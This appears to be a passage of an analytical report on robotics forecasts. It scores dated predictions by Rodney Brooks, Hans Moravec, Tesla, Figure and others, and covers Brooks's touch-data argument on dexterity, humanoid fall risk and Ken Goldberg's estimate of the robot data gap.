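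Forecasts can be too late for single feats and too early for whole occupations, because an occupation requires thousands of successes a day, at a competitive cost and in varied conditions, whereas a feat requires only one success on camera. Experience with software is therefore a good reason to expect the first demonstration of a new robot skill sooner than experts predict, particularly as general models begin to control robots. It is a much weaker reason to expect robots to do whole jobs sooner, because past forecasts of when they would do so in physical work have been too early.

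## Dated predictions by Rodney Brooks and by robot builders

Unlike the hundreds of anonymous respondents behind a survey median, some roboticists and company heads have made dated predictions under their own names and may have to defend them later. Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has the most systematic record of such predictions. He has worked on humanoids since 1992, and another of his companies sold thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories and laboratories.

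### Brooks's dates and his own scoring

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. He chose 32 years because he will be 95 by then and probably too tired to keep arguing about the results.

He used three kinds of date. "By" a year means that the event will have happened by then. "No earlier than" a year means that it won't happen sooner. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. These are the entries closest to the forecast:

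| Event | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's view by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with a free choice of stops | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo seems to do this, but with human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
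| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 ("I hope!") | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open, "not at all there" |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | Not in my lifetime | Open |

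None of the entries is about robots that set their own goals. The last two come closest, and Brooks places both after 2046.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic. A few months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, leaving 19 open, none of them due before 2030.

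Brooks's good score is less impressive because a "no earlier than" date can be wrong only if the event happens before it. His prediction that a robot as attentive as a dog will arrive no earlier than 2048 will count as correct even if nobody ever builds one. His record is therefore good evidence that robots arrive later than enthusiasts expect, but weak evidence about when they will arrive.

### Checking the entries against events

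Brooks's taxi prediction for 2032 appears to have been wrong. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described and that it arrived eight years early. But he puts the prediction in "hemming and hawing", a category he added in 2025 for achievements that differ from what companies had promised, because people were expecting cars that needed no human help. The Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) reports this objection alongside Waymo's description of its technology as "always in control from pickup to destination".

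Brooks is right about the promises, but his 2018 entry didn't mention remote help. He also wrote that cars were believed to need this help every few miles. The Californian filings for late 2026 imply about 200 miles between stops that involved remote staff, although they don't count advice given to moving cars. His complaint that Waymo often won't stop exactly where he wants is a better defence, because the entry does require that passengers can freely choose where to stop.

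Brooks will probably be right that driverless services won't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027, but by a smaller margin than he expected. In mid-2026 he thought Waymo would finish the year in ten cities and would then need a fivefold increase in 2027. It was in 15 by October. Driverless services would still have to reach at least 35 more cities by the deadline, and Waymo has just suspended its freeway rides.

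The entry on homes is harder to judge. In mid-2026, Brooks dismissed the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. About two months later, Figure's robots worked in 30 real but empty and apparently tidy homes. That trial weakens his claim that companies avoid real homes, but it doesn't meet the entry's requirement for steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Even if it did, 2026 is no earlier than the date he gave.

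In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was years from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that it might never happen. That prediction had failed by October, when Tesla's Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports that Tesla had not applied for the federal exemption that cars without pedals require, so the service may not last in its present form.

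Brooks also sometimes scores his own predictions generously. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, even though he explains in the same scorecard that they are a form of deep learning. He applies a strict definition to driverless cars and a loose one to language models, and both choices improve his score.

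### Forecasts to 2036

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (March 2025), Brooks made predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036. He predicted that humanoids' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He also predicted that the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless cars are profitable.

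Brooks's prediction that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" is hard to refute, because the word is not a measurement and he adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still deserve it. In September 2025 he made a clearer claim, that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Figure's robot has since loaded parts at BMW for months, and about 250 of Unitree's humanoids do paid work. Brooks will have been wrong if audited accounts show that such a job made money before late 2035.

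Deccan Herald reports that Brooks plans to write a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years, which is his longest forecast.

### Why Brooks thinks video cannot teach dexterity

The September 2025 claim comes from Brooks's essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. They hoped to repeat the success of machine learning with speech, images and text, where programs learned the rules from huge amounts of data.

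Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the data carefully in all three cases. Speech programs receive sound divided into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image programs use a network structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already split into words and parts of words. People had spent decades, or millennia for writing, learning to record and transmit these signals. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

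Hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long, although her sight was unaffected and she could still feel forces in her muscles.

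Brooks also thinks that a policy, which turns each sensation directly into a movement, is the wrong thing to teach a robot. He suspects that people instead follow a plan, such as "find the keys, then pull them out", and use touch to adjust it as they go. He is more confident about the missing touch data than about his further suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

### Results without a sense of touch

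Physical Intelligence provided the first serious test about three months later. Brooks had mentioned Benjie Holson's chores, including washing peanut butter off the robot's own hand, as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. The company's robots washed off the peanut butter and used a key, with plain grippers and wrist cameras but no force sensors.

This result counts against the idea that difficult handling always requires touch sensors. It doesn't refute the argument about video, because people had steered those robots through each chore and recorded the movements. Figure's trial in 30 homes is closer to what Brooks was criticising. The large gain from earlier training on videos of people shows that the robots learned something useful from them. But Figure also collected robot data for the chores, and towels, toys and pillows can be handled with a clumsy grip.

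Other tasks can't be done by sight at all. Brooks's example is reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk, he replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for many factory or nursing jobs.

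A second reader raised the better objection that dexterity could surprise researchers as language did. Language models mastered language without experience of the things words refer to, which many researchers had thought impossible, and Brooks admits that this made his head spin. But the reader also noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from and that their mistakes do less damage than a robot's.

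The best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, according to Hindustan Times, if dexterity means how the fingers can move. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says they still can't match human sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. Mediafax's *Roboții prepară cocktailuri și aleargă la maraton* (2026) describes hands that grip delicately and sensors that can detect contact with human skin. Such sensors are useful for safety but fall far short of the 1,000 receptors in each human fingertip.

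Some researchers are starting to collect the data Brooks wants. A group at MIT led by Pulkit Agrawal attaches a robot hand to a glove, so that a person's fingers move the robot's fingers while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Brooks welcomes this as a small step.

Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, disagrees with Brooks about how much dexterity robots need. He told Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots can be valuable without matching human hands. That is surely true for moving boxes and folding towels, but it is a weaker defense of companies that promise a robot able to do any manual job, the promise Brooks attacks.

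### Large robots that fall

Brooks also objects that humanoids are physically dangerous. People walk partly by storing energy in springy tendons, but most humanoids have stiff bodies and use powerful motors to correct each wobble. If a correction fails, the fast-moving legs can hit anyone nearby.

Size makes this much worse. If a robot grows by a factor s in every direction, its mass grows by s³, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy for the same movements. A fall releases energy equal to mgh, where m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. Since h also doubles, the fall releases 16 times as much energy. Brooks therefore advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, even if they feel safe beside a half-size one.

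Builders can avoid part of this rule by making tall robots light, as 1X did with the 30-kilogram NEO, which it calls uniquely safe. But Brooks points out that a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. Wheels are another solution, and he expects many successful "humanoids" to have them.

A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility replied that a humanoid safe enough to work beside people in industry was 24 months away, and called that timeline conservative. The 24 months end in autumn 2027. Making humanoids safe in homes will be harder, because children and pets don't keep their distance.

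### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, reaches a similar conclusion from the amount of data available. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings covered about one year. If robots collected one year of data per year, they would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

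He thinks robots may even need more data than language models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted a sentence, which is a single sequence of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000, with a hand, which can move in around 20 independent ways. If each of those had only ten positions, the hand would have 10²⁰ possible poses. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty for today's robots, because a simple gripper on an arm needs only seven numbers: three for position, three for angle and one for opening.

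The 100,000 years is a warning about current methods, not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to the rate of collection:

| Source of data | Years of data collected per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in 2025 | About 1 | 100,000 years |
| Parcel robots of Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics | 5.5 | 18,000 years |
| Videos that people upload to Figure | 2,100 | 48 years |
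| 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 8,300 | 12 years |
| 20,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 16,700 | 6 years |

The last two rows are no longer far-fetched. Tesla intends to use 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus humanoids for training, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026). Data collection can also accelerate. If uploads to Figure doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the sixth year.

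Raw hours are a poor measure, though, because thousands of robots repeating one job produce less useful training data than a few hundred doing different jobs. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, cleans a customer's home free for three hours while the cleaner wears sensors. Hindustan Times reports that later visits cost from $10 an hour, apparently because a second recording of the same home is less useful. AgiBot has built a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai that includes a mock convenience store, where people steer robots through varied tasks.

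Goldberg doubted in 2025 that the other two sources, video and simulation, would help much. Videos don't record the exact three-dimensional motion of the fingers, and simulators get friction and small deformations slightly wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. His objection to simulation still holds for most handling of objects, but his objection to video looks weaker after Figure's trial, which suggests that a robot can learn from imprecise examples if it also gets some precise ones.

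GPT-6 Astra challenges the calculation at a more basic level, because it can control a robot arm without extra robot data. Robots may therefore not need a separate 100,000 years of recordings, since the data that language models use already contains some of the information robots need. Astra's failures at precise tasks suggest that the rest still has to come from physical experience.

Goldberg recommends getting that experience from robots already in commercial use. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data in four years. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help. They combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one at a time. As the robots master one job, their data helps them learn a related one, such as stacking parcels after sorting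 them. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether this approach or more data is better.

Both sceptics have a commercial interest in the answer. Goldberg's company sells the kind of robot he recommends, and Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather fund humanoids. Goldberg does expect general-purpose robots to become common eventually and hopes to live to see it, but he gives no date.

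### Moravec's lizard and his human-level machine

Hans Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, was far more hopeful. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He also predicted that by 2040 a freely moving machine would have the intellectual abilities of a human.

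He based the dates on computing power. A home computer in 2008 carried out about 10,000 million instructions per second, and he estimated that matching a human brain would take 10,000 times as much power, or about 13.3 doublings. Computers would catch up in 20 years if their power doubled every 18 months, or in 27 years if it doubled every two years. On the way, robots would pass through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey. At the monkey stage, a robot might explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please them.

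The first prediction failed, although it covered only two years. In 2026, robots vacuum floors and deliver food, but a separate machine does each job, and robots take out the garbage only in laboratories. Moravec underestimated how long reliability would take, though he described the problem well. He reported that customers wanted six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down stairs.

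The abilities also arrived in the opposite order from the one Moravec expected. He thought simple chores would come first and abstract reasoning last, although his own paradox implied that reasoning would be easier to automate.

He also said that finding skills robots can't master, even with enough computing power to match the brain, would count against his prediction. Computing power has since passed his estimate, but robots still lack many such skills. They also lack the data, software and hands they need, so this doesn't prove that the brain has some special ability that computers lack. But computing power alone can no longer justify the date of 2040.

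### Optimus, Figure and a robot that builds robots

Tesla has delayed its humanoid robot, Optimus, several times. It had planned to build at least 50,000 in 2026 but did not start its high-volume line in Fremont, California, until October. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla gave no number of robots built, no price and no sales date. The first robots go to an internal "Optimus Academy" to collect training data before they do any factory work.

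Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, now expects the company to take at least a year to reach a rate of 20,000 robots a week and to deliver the first ones to outside customers around the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). Robots for homes would come later than robots for industry. Making 20,000 a week is just over a million a year, more than the market researcher IDC expects the world to make in 2030.

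Musk has become more open about the work still needed on Optimus's hands, durability and AI. He told investors that nobody should sell a robot that breaks after a few weeks. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) quotes Tesla's view that the production line has shown its process to be "suitable for a commercial product", but a company can show that it can build a robot long before anyone shows that the robot is useful.

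The first phase of the "master plan" of Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, as Brooks quotes it, is to build a complete humanoid, achieve human-like manipulation and put humanoids into the labour force. Figure has made real progress on all three, but the plan gives no year for any of them, so nobody can say whether the company is late.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, has made the boldest short-term prediction. He told Hindustan Times in late 2026 that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself. He argues that AI can already plan complex work, so a robot will be able to combine dexterous acts as soon as it can perform them reliably.

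Tests of general models support the first half of that argument, since Astra understands tasks much better than it carries them out. The second half assumes that reliable dexterity is almost here, which Brooks and Goldberg dispute. Robots could barely start assembling furniture in early 2026, and building a robot also involves cables and small screws. A single demonstration at a specially arranged bench by late 2028 is plausible. It would matter for robot production, but it wouldn't show that the same robot could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

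### The record on both sides

The table also includes claims by others. Moravec recalls the hopes of the 1950s, Brooks collected the promises about cars, and Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia.

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots clean floors and mow lawns (experts) | 1950s | Within a decade or two | Decades late |
| Person-sized robots do simple chores (Moravec) | 2008 | 2010 | Missed |
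| A mobile robot has human intellectual abilities (Moravec) | 2008 | 2040 | Open |
| Eighteen promises about self-driving cars (executives) | Around 2017 | 2025 or earlier | All missed, by Brooks's strict count |
| No driverless taxi with a free choice of stops (Brooks) | 2018 | Before 2032 | Probably wrong |
| Capable humanoids are "a few years" away (Huang) | March 2025 | Before 2030 | Open |
| No profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity (Brooks) | September 2025 | Before late 2035 | Open |
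| 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin (Musk) | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, and cut to about 60 within weeks |
| At least 50,000 Optimus robots (Tesla) | 2025 | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Humanoids in 10% of US homes (a chief executive Brooks doesn't name) | By January 2026 | 2030 | Open, but would take about 13 million robots |
| 20,000 Optimus robots a week (Musk) | October 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Open |
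| A robot that can assemble its own siblings (Gajewski) | Late 2026 | Late 2028 | Open |

Optimists and sceptics have both made the mistake of treating one ingredient as decisive. Moravec thought enough computing power would produce capable robots. Brooks thought the lack of touch data would prevent them from becoming dexterous, and Goldberg used arithmetic to make a similar argument about the shortage of robot recordings. In practice, no one ingredient has been enough, and engineers have sometimes worked around a missing one with partial substitutes such as wrist cameras and videos of people.

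Builders and sceptics have also confused demonstrations with products. Builders often promise a product after a demonstration, although reliability, safety and manufacturing then take years. Sceptics sometimes conclude from the lack of a product that the next demonstration is far away too. Brooks has usually been right about products, though even he expected faster progress on robots that help elderly people than anyone has made. His worst errors were about services that began on a small scale or with some human help.

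Vague wording has helped both sides avoid being held to their mistaken predictions. "Self-driving", "dexterous" and "humanoid" can each describe a machine that falls short of what the person who first promised it had in mind. Very few of the claims in the table name the task, the kind of place, the success rate and the amount of human help allowed, which a reader would need to score them without argument.
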